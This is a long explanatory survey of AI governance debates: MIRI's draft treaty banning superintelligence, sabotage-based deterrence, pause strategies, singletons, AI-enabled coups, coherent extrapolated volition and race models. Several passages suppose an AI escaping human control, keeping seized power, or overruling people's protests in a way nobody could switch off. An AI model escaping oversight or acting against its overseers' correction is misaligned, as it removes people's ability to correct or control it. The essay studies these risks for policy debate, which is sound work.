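Large data centres are hard to hide. The draft would require every country to register its large clusters and move them into declared facilities within 120 days.

Research is harder to monitor. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Inspectors could interview these people, track where they work, and place auditors in organisations likely to break the rules. Other countries could grant asylum to whistleblowers and their families. But millions of people know the basics of AI, and Scher and colleagues concede that a project to develop a different kind of AI might need only a few researchers and common hardware.

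The draft is weakest where its two most important members, the United States and China, have to check each other. If someone reports a secret site, the host country must admit inspectors within 24 hours, but only if the Executive Council agrees by consensus, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory. The draft compensates by having each country gather its own intelligence and by forbidding both to interfere with the other's satellites and similar means of surveillance. That resembles Cold War arms control, which worked best for large objects such as missile silos.

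The draft also assumes that existing models can do little harm by themselves. Scher and colleagues write that once an AI can substantially automate AI research, inspectors must control how people use models as well as how they train them, which would be much more invasive. In August 2025 they thought models had not obviously reached that point. METR's finding that AI has since roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic suggests that a ban that controls only training may already be out of date. Small clusters can also run many of the open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

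### How states would enforce it

Against a country that broke the rules or refused to join, coalition members would start with sanctions, visa bans and appeals to the United Nations Security Council. If these failed, or there was no time for them, any member could take what the draft calls "Protective Actions". It could sabotage the project's computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. The member would have to state publicly what it was attacking and what would make it stop, and it could not annex territory or use the attack to change a government. The other members would promise not to retaliate.

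States have acted this way without such a treaty, as when Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. If China bombed a data centre in Texas, an American president would be under enormous pressure to respond, even if an earlier president had signed such a treaty.

A country could leave the agreement, but it would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment. Other members could still attack it if it later tried to build a superintelligence. The withdrawal terms are meant to stop countries from doing what North Korea did when it left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb despite sanctions.

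### Whether someone would build it anyway

Many people who fear superintelligence still work on it because they expect others to build it if they do not. Scher and colleagues give Elon Musk as an example. A company that thinks this way may be right that stopping alone would change little. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but let everyone else continue, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

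A worldwide ban is different, because everyone would stop together. Whether a government would secretly break it depends partly on how dangerous it thinks superintelligence is. Let *W* be the value to that government of being the only one to have a superintelligence, *D* the harm of extinction, and *p* the probability of catastrophe. If everyone else is keeping the ban, breaking it has positive expected value only if (1 − p)W is greater than pD, or equivalently if *p* is below W/(W + D). A government that considers extinction ten times as bad as sole possession is good would keep the ban if it put the risk above about 9%, but would break it if it put the risk at 2%.

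A government that believes a rival is secretly building a superintelligence faces much of the risk whether or not it builds one too, and building one at least offers a chance of winning. A ban can therefore collapse even among governments that all accept the danger, if they cannot see what the others are doing. Scher and colleagues expect leaders to find the political will once they understand the risk, but understanding would not be enough without inspections that both sides trust. Leaders would also have to agree on how large the risk is, and experts still disagree about that.

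The Non-Proliferation Treaty gives a rough idea of how long such a ban might last. In the 56 years since it took effect in 1970, three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) have tested their first nuclear bomb. If countries broke an AI ban at the same average rate, the ban would have a 59% chance of lasting ten years without a breach, a 34% chance of lasting twenty and a 7% chance of lasting fifty.

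The comparison with nuclear weapons may make an AI ban look less workable than it would be. A bomb protects the country that owns it, while an unfriendly superintelligence would kill its builders too. An AI ban could also include a promise to attack any country that left, which the members of the nuclear treaty never made. On the other hand, a ban would be harder to enforce in one respect, because software can be copied easily and plutonium can't. The nuclear record makes it plausible that institutions would fail eventually, as the singleton argument requires, but it gives much less reason to think that they couldn't hold out for ten or fifteen years while researchers worked on alignment.

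### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists think governments will restrain one another without a treaty. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a state that sees a rival racing towards superintelligence has a reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds, because the rival could either lose control of its AI and endanger everyone or keep control and dominate everyone else. Since every state knows this, none should dare to make an open bid for supremacy. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

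A government can begin sabotaging an AI project covertly, using spies to steal plans and then hackers or bribed employees to spoil a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. If this fails, it can shut down a data centre's cooling or power, then strike the building with missiles, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Data centres are vulnerable to these attacks. Burying one would take three to five times as long as building it above ground and might cost several hundred billion dollars, and spies could still get in.

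Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the dangerous abilities that would trigger it, and because a treaty without verification or the threat of force would be ineffective. MIRI's draft includes both, so this criticism largely does not apply to it. The last resort in both MIRI's draft and MAIM is an attack on a data centre. The draft specifies beforehand which activities would justify an attack, while MAIM leaves states to work this out, although its proponents recommend inspections, agreed steps of escalation and data centres far from cities.

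*Against racing to AGI* (2025) supports deterrence as one promising strategy but argues that it is unlikely to stop AI progress permanently. If AI projects became resistant to hacking and other sabotage, rivals could stop them only with missiles, which would make the standoff dangerously unstable. Rivals also have no obvious moment to attack, because AI has been speeding up AI research gradually, with no event as clear as a nuclear test.

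In early 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) already described the position of the AI superpowers, but progress has accelerated since then. They could answer that no state has yet made the bid for monopoly that MAIM is supposed to deter, but a superintelligence built by mistake in an ordinary commercial race would be just as dangerous. They intend the standoff to gain time and push states towards inspections, not to last for decades.

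### Many institutions instead of one

Critch objects to leaving the rescue of humanity to one laboratory and proposes that many institutions share the work. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* he imagines an "AI immune system", in which the internet is much more secure and a network of devices could use electromagnetic pulses to disable any computers that seem to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one organisation imposed it all, but a pivotal process if some countries designed the devices, others installed them and companies improved the software. Critch thinks a process is safer because it changes the world piece by piece and alarms fewer people, though he does not claim that humanity will manage the coordination.

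Yudkowsky asked in the comments who would run the "world global dictatorship" behind the devices, how it would monitor every computer, and what violence it would use against countries that refused. He said he talked about burning all GPUs because he wanted to be frank about how frightening such plans are. Another commenter pointed out that a false alarm would fire a weapon, and asked what would happen if the device was in the United States and the suspected AI was in China.

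These questions apply equally to the ban that Yudkowsky later supported. MIRI's draft at least answers them, with limits on chips, rules for inspections and a list of permitted attacks. Spreading the work among many institutions doesn't reduce the amount of monitoring or force required, but it changes who controls them. If a network needs twenty governments to cooperate, any one of them will find it harder to misuse but easier to obstruct.

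### Three kinds of pause and how they could backfire

Bostrom, who leans towards developing AGI quickly and then perhaps pausing briefly before its full deployment, distinguishes three ways to pause.

| | A leading company gives up its lead | A government orders a moratorium | An international agreement prohibits new systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stops | One developer | Developers in one country | Developers everywhere, if enforcement works |
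| What ends it | A competitor catches up | The government changes its mind | The members lift it, or somebody breaks it |
| Main danger | It is too short to help | Work moves abroad or to the military | It becomes permanent or leads to tyranny |

He finds the first relatively attractive because it needs no new authority and ends by itself. But the leading developers are at most months apart, so none has much lead to give up. As a compromise, he suggests that the United States and China could suspend their largest training runs for a fixed time, while inspectors check that the biggest data centres are idle. Checking that a data centre is idle is easier than finding out what a busy one is doing.

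Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or the campaign for one, could do harm. MIRI's draft came out before his paper but addresses several of them.

**Work could continue in secret.** A pause might give the lead to secret projects or to the least cooperative states. The draft would counter this with chip tracking, inspections and worldwide enforcement, which should work as long as dangerous projects need large clusters. Bostrom also fears that an exemption for national security would push AI work into the military. The draft covers military data centres but allows less intrusive checks on them, so a government could cheat more easily there.

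**Training methods could keep improving during the pause.** If they improved threefold each year, a developer could get 243 times as much out of the same chips when a five-year pause ended, and the world would have had no chance to get used to the models in between. If a research ban held the improvement to 1.2 times a year, the figure would be only 2.5. This is a strong argument for the research ban if the pause is meant to last more than a year or two.

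**Enforcement could lead to tyranny.** Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because between one and ten people might end up controlling an aligned superintelligence. But they also think developers are not on track to solve alignment in time, in which case the present course leads to extinction rather than tyranny. Their reply should carry more weight with people who are more optimistic about alignment than they are.

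**A short pause could become permanent.** Bostrom compares humanity to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. The people in charge will usually be neither very old nor very ill, so on each planned launch date they may prefer to wait a little longer. MIRI's draft would lift its restrictions only when conditions were safe, for example after alignment researchers had built a record of success over several years. But the Executive Council decides by consensus, so either the United States or China could keep the restrictions in place forever.

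**The pause could come too early.** People might conclude that it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. Bostrom expects researchers to learn most about safety once they have the actual system to study. Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone has trained a dangerous system, because nobody can tell in advance which training run will produce one and because chips are spreading to more places. A late pause would probably teach researchers more per month, but the owners of a finished AGI would have to leave it unused and protect it from theft while their competitors caught up. An early pause would have to last longer, but inspectors would have an easier job.

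### The law in late 2026

No major power has adopted anything like MIRI's draft. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that a June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the US government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. Yet that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and did not let them return until 1 July.

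The European Union has broader formal powers. The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026) that since August the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their sale under the AI Act. It can fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act also protects whistleblowers, as MIRI's draft would. But some lawyers think its research exemption covers the testing of unreleased models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). That would be a serious gap, because a superintelligence could escape or be stolen before it went on sale.

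China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies in October. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) says the draft covers some models, agents and computing clusters but exempts technology that is already public. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. The controls would not limit what Chinese companies build at home.

None of these measures limits how capable an AI a company may train. The American case shows that a government can take a leading model off the market, but the usual tool is export control, which countries use mainly to stay ahead of one another. A ban would require these governments to give up the advantage they are trying to protect.

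### When a ban becomes a singleton

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) examines the general problem by comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) and some grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Governments might have tried to ban glass, search homes and execute people for owning the wrong materials, and they would probably still have lost many cities.

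Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from doing what almost everyone condemns, and they cannot reliably solve the gravest problems between themselves. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. "Devastation" here means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. Bostrom does not claim that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

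Bostrom proposes two remedies: policing good enough to stop almost any individual, and global governance strong enough to control states. Superintelligence might require governance first and later policing as well. As long as building it takes 100,000 chips, only states and large companies can do so, and an institution that could control them would be enough. If it ever takes only three chips, someone would also have to monitor private homes. Bostrom warns that both remedies could serve a despot. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and also points to the dangers of relying too much on governance.

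Bostrom doubts that governments can safely wait until the danger is obvious. Everyone recognized the threat of nuclear war during the Cold War, yet decades of effort brought only limited disarmament. A new danger might leave governments only days to respond, while a surveillance system takes years to build. He suggests a society could build one in advance and keep it mostly switched off, although he admits its existence would make oppression more likely.

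Together these remedies would come close to the supremacy and control that Bostrom requires of a singleton. MIRI's draft falls short of this. If the United States or China broke the agreement, the other could stop it only by sabotage or war. The Executive Council would also have no say over taxes or borders.

The enforcer of a ban that no state could ever break would very probably be a singleton, whether it was a world government, a dominant superpower or a permanent alliance. It would have to be able to defeat any country or coalition that resisted, find every hidden project and keep anyone from taking these powers away. It might use them only against AI, but a singleton can leave most of its powers unused. Bostrom notes that a single superpower able to impose order in an emergency would in theory be enough to protect a vulnerable world.

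The claim that only a singleton can permanently prevent unfriendly superintelligence is separate from the claim that only an AI singleton can. The first is plausible if the danger is permanent, because any international order that a strong state can defy will probably fail eventually. The second also requires that no human singleton could prevent it, and we can't infer that from the record of treaties between sovereign states. A better argument for the second claim would be that people could not monitor enough computers without an AI's help, but that AI might be much weaker than a superintelligence and take orders from the people enforcing the ban.

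If the danger is temporary, humanity may not need a singleton of either kind. Bostrom allows that a vulnerability can close when someone invents a protection against it, and a reliable method of alignment might be such a protection. MIRI's researchers see their ban as a way to gain time. One way they suggest it could end is with a single AI project, under worldwide monitoring, "that proceeds with due caution". If that project succeeded while the rest of the world was still under the ban, its superintelligence would have no rival at first.

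## The dangers of a singleton and of trying to build one

A superintelligence without a rival could stop anyone from building an unfriendly AI, but nobody could stop the superintelligence if it turned out to be harmful. Trying to build one is also dangerous because other developers and governments would have reason to fear the project long before it succeeded.

### No outside world to correct it

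Bostrom considers it a major risk that a singleton would turn out badly. When a state turns out badly, the rest of the world limits the damage. A state with a ruinous economy may lose out to its competitors. Other states may invade or intervene, some of its people may leave, and foreign technology may gradually reach it. More successful countries also give its people a model for reform or revolution. Millions of East Germans, for example, moved west, and many who stayed could watch West German television. People living under a bad singleton would have no other country to move to or use as a model.

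Permanence makes this worse. If 1% of good governments turn bad each year and 4% of bad ones recover, about a fifth are bad at any time in the long run, but a bad period lasts only 25 years on average. If a singleton has just a 0.1% chance of turning bad each year but can never recover, it has a 63% chance of turning permanently bad within a thousand years. A singleton therefore has to be almost perfectly stable to be safer than ordinary states in the long run. Better surveillance or mind control might make it that stable, but they would also stabilize a singleton that was bad from the start.

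Bostrom replies that a good singleton could keep many different societies within it. They could compete, copy each other's successes and take in each other's emigrants. That would protect people from a bad society but not from a bad agency at the top. Democratic control, which Bostrom's definition allows, would help more because voters could remove bad leaders, provided the leaders still needed other people's cooperation to rule.

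### Makers who serve themselves

The people who build an AI singleton would probably control it at first, and they might keep it for themselves. According to *AI-enabled coups* (2025), the people most likely to seize power with AI are leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials, who could do so even in an established democracy. They would use AIs that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking.

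Until now even dictators have needed soldiers and civil servants, who may refuse orders. In August 1991, hardliners who tried to take over the Soviet Union failed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. Someone whose soldiers and officials were all obedient AIs would not face such refusals. Aligning the AIs with their operator's wishes would increase the danger, because they would then carry out a coup reliably.

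A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* argues that a human coup would also make it much easier for a misaligned AI to take over. The plotters would have to trust their AIs to seize power and could not easily use other people to control them. It would be good evidence of alignment if the AIs handed the power over, but if they kept power, the plotters would already have removed everyone who might have resisted.

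Training AIs never to help anyone seize power is an obvious safeguard, but a project to build a Friendly singleton would need an exception, because its plan requires an AI to gain supreme power. Somebody would have to decide when the exception applied, and the project's leaders would be the best informed to judge but would also have the most to gain.

### Whose values it should follow

Even honest makers of a singleton must choose its values, and their choice may last forever. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, warns against giving an AI a short list of moral principles. Human psychology contains hundreds of drives, so an AI designed to serve only ten of them might take away people's liberty to keep them safe, because liberty was not on the list. A list would also preserve its writers' blind spots. Parts of the United States had racially segregated buses within living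 memory, and later generations may be just as horrified by something that seems harmless now. Yudkowsky suggests keeping chimpanzees in cages as a possible example.

Yudkowsky's alternative is for the AI to work out what humanity would want on reflection. Suppose Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky would say that Fred's "volition" is to have box B, because he would choose it if he knew the facts. The AI would apply the same idea to everyone, on much harder questions. It would model people's minds and estimate what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had matured further together. The wishes on which people would then agree are humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. The AI would act on those wishes, and leave the choice open where it could not predict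 what people would want.

A strong, settled wish among 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused one among 60%, because agreement does not mean a majority vote. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to steer everyone towards a particular future. Within two days of writing these rules, Yudkowsky doubted that programmers should build them in, because the rules might make their first attempt too hard to correct.

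Yudkowsky wanted CEV to be a starting point that would determine what should replace it. The replacement might be another AI, a constitution or nothing at all, in which case the AI would shut itself down. If people's wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate, a young AI should stop safely or call a programmer.

The main difficulty is that somebody has to define extrapolation before the AI can do it. For example, the AI might simulate a devout woman thinking for a thousand years. She might become an atheist if the programmers' definition puts her alone in a library, but remain a believer if it puts her among friends who share her faith. In either case, she might approve of the process afterward. Yudkowsky concedes that different starting definitions could lead to different, self-consistent results, and that the programmers must choose where to start.

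Checking the result would be hard too. Yudkowsky thinks that if someone has heard an argument and still disagrees, a friend should not overrule him by appealing to what he "really" wants. An AI following CEV would sometimes have to go further than a friend should, and the people it served might be unable to understand some of its conclusions. Yudkowsky intends it to change its rules if they would horrify people. But the AI itself would have to judge whether a protest showed that it had made a mistake or only that people did not yet understand. If it was a singleton and judged wrongly, nobody could switch it off.

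### Whether people would be free

Even a singleton with excellent values might take away people's freedom. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said in 1970 that once computers had control, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023) argues that being kept as pets would be a disaster however kind the owners were.

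Sparrow relies on the republican theory of freedom developed by the philosopher Philip Pettit. On this view, people are unfree if somebody could stop them at will from doing what they want, even if nobody does. The more familiar "negative" view of liberty counts them as free as long as nobody actually stops them. For Pettit, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other could make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the powerful party to respect the interests and opinions of those it affects. A slave with a gentle master is therefore unfree, because the master could still interfere at will. Citizens of a democracy can be free although its laws restrict them, because they can contest those laws.

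Pettit also proposes an "eyeball test", which people pass if they can look one another in the eye as equals, without grovelling. Sparrow thinks humanity would fail this test with a superintelligence. People would try to please it as dogs please their owners, and they would struggle to make plans while worrying about how it might react.

Sparrow argues that a Friendly AI that interfered only in people's interests would still be a benevolent dictator, because people could do as they liked only for as long as it permitted. Sparrow sees some merit in the suggestion that the AI could instead act as an executive, carrying out whatever people decided after discussing it among themselves, but thinks that a free people must also be able to check a government that has stopped listening, in the last resort by overthrowing it. Writers on superintelligence generally assume that nobody could overthrow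 one.

Sparrow argues that people would not be free even under an AI guaranteed never to want to harm them, because it would still have the power to do so. For them to be free, the AI would have to be unable to act against them, presumably because its makers had fixed what it could desire. He doubts that anyone could impose such limits on a superintelligence. If they could, they might also permanently build in a mistaken idea of people's interests.

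Yudkowsky has imagined a singleton that would feel much less like a master. In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), he pictures a superintelligence that sets up better rules for the world, fades into the background, "silent as the laws of Nature once were", and finally vanishes when nobody needs it any more. In 2004 he had suggested that an AI might establish a small set of background rules that anyone could learn. He noted that people already live under background rules, including the rule that they grow old and die.

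Unlike ageing, however, an AI that enforces three rules could decide to enforce a hundred. Its restraint would make daily life better, but the AI would still hold the power, so Sparrow's objection would remain. Bostrom's democratic singleton would meet the objection only if voters could enforce their decisions, which would be harder against a superintelligence than against human rulers.

Vanishing would fully answer the objection, but it would also end the protection, so it would be safe only if the danger from unfriendly AI had passed or people could deal with it themselves. Yudkowsky adds that he could not program the AI to withdraw, because that would impose his own preferences on everyone else.

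Sparrow's answer is to reconsider whether to research AI at all. But if only a singleton can permanently stop everyone from building superintelligence, a permanent ban would also put people under an authority they could not overthrow. His argument is still a good reason to prefer a temporary ban, and to prefer human enforcers, who depend on officials and soldiers who might disobey. It is a weaker reason to reject a Friendly singleton if the only alternative is extinction. Sparrow allows that there may be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets.

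### Planning to shut down rivals

People outside the project might act against it before they knew whether the singleton was benevolent. In a comment on *What I Think, If Not Why*, Hanson told Yudkowsky that a wish to give everyone a say is still one person's wish, and that many people would see an attempt to build an AI to take over the world "as an act of war against them". Yudkowsky replied that someone who divides a pie into equal shares is not on the same moral level as someone who seizes all of it. His reply addresses the charge of selfishness but not the fear, because other governments would still have to trust strangers to share the pie fairly, with no way to take it back.

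In 2022, Critch examined the case for forcibly shutting down rival AGI projects, which he had heard from dozens of people, at least a dozen of whom were serious. They said AGI could cause human extinction unless its makers aligned it with great care. If the first group to build a safe AGI let other projects continue, one of those projects would probably build an unsafe AGI eventually. They concluded that the first group should use its AGI to destroy everyone else's hardware, perhaps with nanotechnology or with drones carrying small electromagnetic weapons.

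Critch accepted that AGI is dangerous and that letting other projects continue is dangerous, but he rejected the conclusion that the first group must stop them alone, because the whole world would be letting them continue, not just that group. Even before the first group has an AGI, it will probably have AIs with surprising abilities. It can demonstrate these to influential outsiders who had doubted they were possible, and then help those outsiders write and enforce regulations. Critch agreed that humanity should develop ways to disable hardware in an emergency, for instance if an AGI leaked onto the internet. But he did not want AGI developers to plan this, and he proposed sharing the work among many institutions.

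He also expected that the intention would do harm even if nobody acted on it. A project that plans to shut down all the others must hire people who can tolerate hostility to the rest of the world, and such people will find it hard to cooperate with other institutions. As the team grows, its members will know each other less well and may suspect anyone with unusual opinions of wanting to betray the plan. If the team does build a powerful AI, its members will feel pressure to use it before competitors can defend themselves.

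Former employees will also spread word of the plan. Other companies will then race harder, partly to keep some control over the future and partly to try their own ideas about safety. Their staff will also fear for their lives, since an attack on the companies' hardware might go wrong and kill people.

Nobody has tested these predictions, because no leading developer has announced such a plan. Commenters on *What I Think, If Not Why* predicted some of the same problems in a secret Friendly AI project. One asked what the team would do if an insider threatened to go public unless the team changed the AI's values. Another thought that a programmer who cared enough to keep the secret might also care enough to kill a colleague who was about to give the AI the wrong values.

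Renouncing the plan would not remove all the fear. A project with a large enough lead to shut down its rivals threatens them whatever its leaders intend, and those leaders may change their minds once they have the power. Still, a project that openly renounces the plan, lets outsiders inspect its work and shares control with them gives its rivals much less reason to race.

### A model of the race

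*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a mathematical model to show how hostility between developers can make them less careful. Each developer has an ability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow it down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the developer with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

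A developer values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity" towards the rival. It doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose developer A has an ability of 0.8, developer B has 0.6, and each knows the other's ability. Enmity is 1, so each considers the other's success worthless. If A takes every precaution, its score is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2. B can beat that by setting its safety just below 0.8, which gives it nearly an 80% chance of success. A must then cut its own safety to regain the lead, B cuts again, and so on. They stop when A's safety has fallen to 0.2, because B could then draw level only by abandoning all precautions, which would make its AI certain to cause a disaster. A wins with an 80% chance of disaster, even though it was the abler developer and B never had to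 build anything.

In general, the leader's safety is its lead in ability divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity is 0.5, A can stop at a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If enmity is 0.2, A can take every precaution and still win, because B would rather see A succeed safely than win with an 80% chance of success. The risk for the same two developers with the same technology can therefore range from zero to 80%, depending on how much each minds losing.

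The table shows the chance of disaster before anyone's ability is known, when the maximum ability is 1.

| Developers and enmity | Nobody knows any developer's ability | Each knows only its own ability | Everyone knows every ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

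More developers make the race more dangerous in all these cases. Surprisingly, more information about developers' abilities does too, because a developer who knows that a rival is close behind has a reason to cut safety. Developers who know nothing about their own or others' abilities have less reason, since they cannot tell whether a small cut would decide the race. The danger falls when ability matters more than risk-taking. With two developers, enmity of 1 and full information, raising the maximum ability from 1 to 4 reduces the chance of disaster from 67% to 23%.

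Leading AI companies are now in something like the full-information case, since public benchmarks show how close they are. But the model does not imply that they should hide everything, because it leaves out binding agreements between developers. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. If A and B, with an enmity of 0.5, could both commit to full safety, A would win and succeed for certain. The outcome's value would rise from 0.4 to 1 for A and from 0.2 to 0.5 for B. They could keep such an agreement only if each could check the other's precautions, so they would need to be open about safety even if secrecy about ability would help.

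An enmity of 1 seems extreme when the disaster is extinction, since few people would consider a competitor's success as bad as their own death. It is less extreme if rivals expect the winner to rule forever. A government that thinks a foreign AI would impose a permanent tyranny might see little difference between losing the race and a disaster. A company's plan to disable everyone else's computers would raise enmity in the same way. A promise to follow everyone's extrapolated wishes could lower enmity, but only if rivals believed the winner was willing and able to keep it.

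### Whether a careful developer should go first

People who expect somebody to build superintelligence often conclude that the most careful developer should build it first. Suppose the first superintelligence determines the outcome, and that its chance of causing a catastrophe is 10% if a careful developer builds it and 20% if anyone else does. If the careful developer joins the race and has an even chance of winning, the overall risk falls from 20% to 15%. But if its entry makes everyone hurry and adds five percentage points to every developer's risk, the overall risk returns to 20%. If its example instead lowers its rivals' risk by five points, the overall risk falls to 12.5%. The argument therefore depends on both how careful the developer is and how it affects its rivals.

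Anthropic is the main test of this argument today. Seven former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, largely because they felt that OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough, according to former employees interviewed in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the non-profit Center for AI Safety organised a public protest against the company's course. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI, although the company itself warns that such AI could escape human control and put too much power in too few hands. The statement calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and urges people to reject the company's "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

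*‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports three more specific charges from the Center for AI Safety: that Anthropic presents recursive self-improvement to investors as a core advantage, that in February it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports over 1,000 signatories by 24 November. They include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, MIRI's president Nate Soares, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center, said that the signatories disagree on almost everything else but all see a danger in a company that equates its own dominance with the good of humanity.

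In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. He describes Anthropic's course as a middle way. He also proposes slowing progress so that safety work can keep up, and thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic has committed to giving outside evaluators access like that of its employees. The other steps in his plan depend on coordination, first between companies in democratic countries and then with authoritarian governments.

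Amodei calls the wider strategy a "Race to the Top". As Amodei (2026) describes it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic would show that responsible practices are possible and use competition to spread them. For example, when recruits say they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. He denies that the strategy means trying to finish a safe AI before somebody else finishes an unsafe one, but concedes that it works better for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable and believes people can build AI safely, adding that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

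Amodei is therefore not arguing for a Friendly singleton or proposing to shut down Anthropic's rivals. He and his critics disagree mainly about Anthropic's effect on other developers. Amodei says that the company has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission, and other developers could copy its decision to admit evaluators. But a company that will slow down only if everyone else does has much the same incentives as the developers in the race model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's share prospectus this way. In his summary, Anthropic will not slow frontier development alone, and it says it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve recursive self-improvement.

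In the race model, a careful developer may also gain little by winning narrowly. Suppose A still has an ability of 0.8, but B is reckless and sets its safety at 0.1 whatever A does. B's score is 0.5, so A can win only if its own safety is below 0.3. The chance of disaster is 90% if B wins and just over 70% if A wins narrowly, so A should still try to win, even though it can no longer be very careful.

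If B cuts corners only in order to win, A may do better by refusing to race. Suppose A commits to full safety and B knows it. B then wins with safety just below 0.8, so the chance of disaster is just over 20%, compared with 80% when they race with an enmity of 1. If A cares only about preventing disaster, it should let B win. With more rivals this might not work, since they could still race each other.

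A law that applied to every developer would let A keep its precautions without losing the race to B. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters outside its San Francisco headquarters demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement, according to Nolan. Amodei wants laws that set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, but he does not want to halt AI development. He and the protesters both want legal limits on self-improving AI, but they disagree about how strict the limits should be and whether Anthropic should keep racing until the limits are in place.

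## What benefits a superintelligence could bring

Many people who fear superintelligence also think a good one could bring great benefits. MIRI thinks a machine with the right motivations might cure diseases and disabilities, end food and energy shortages, achieve world peace and give people much longer lives.

In 2003, Bostrom expected a superintelligence to quickly develop almost any technology people could already foresee. He thought it could use advanced nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things molecule by molecule, to eliminate disease, poverty and environmental destruction. It could also let people live indefinitely, by repairing their bodies or uploading their minds, and revive people whose bodies had been frozen after death. He thought the benefits might be so vast that people would not need to haggle over their shares, because even a tiny share would guarantee a very long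 and very good life.

### One gamble or two

Bostrom also argued that superintelligence should come before other dangerous technologies, and his example was nanotechnology. The argument has four steps:

1. If superintelligence is feasible, somebody will probably build it sooner or later, so humanity will have to take that gamble anyway.
2. Advanced nanotechnology would also threaten human survival, because people could use it in war or terrorism.
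3. A superintelligence that turned out well could reduce or remove the danger from nanotechnology.
4. Humanity therefore faces one gamble if superintelligence comes first, and two if nanotechnology does.

Let *s* be the chance that superintelligence causes a catastrophe and *n* the chance that nanotechnology does. Humanity's chance of survival is (1 − *s*) if superintelligence comes first and (1 − *n*)(1 − *s*) if nanotechnology comes first. If *s* is 20% and *n* is 10%, that chance is 80% in the first case and 72% in the second.

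This calculation assumes that *s* is the same in both cases. But if nanotechnology came first, researchers might have more time to work on alignment. In the example, developing nanotechnology first would be safer if the extra time cut the risk from superintelligence from 20% to below about 11%. Bostrom wanted superintelligence built both carefully and soon, but these aims conflict here.

The first step fails if governments can maintain a ban. The third step depends on how much power the superintelligence has. If it had equally strong rivals, it might be unable to stop them, or the states they served, from making nanotechnological weapons, so the argument works best for a singleton.

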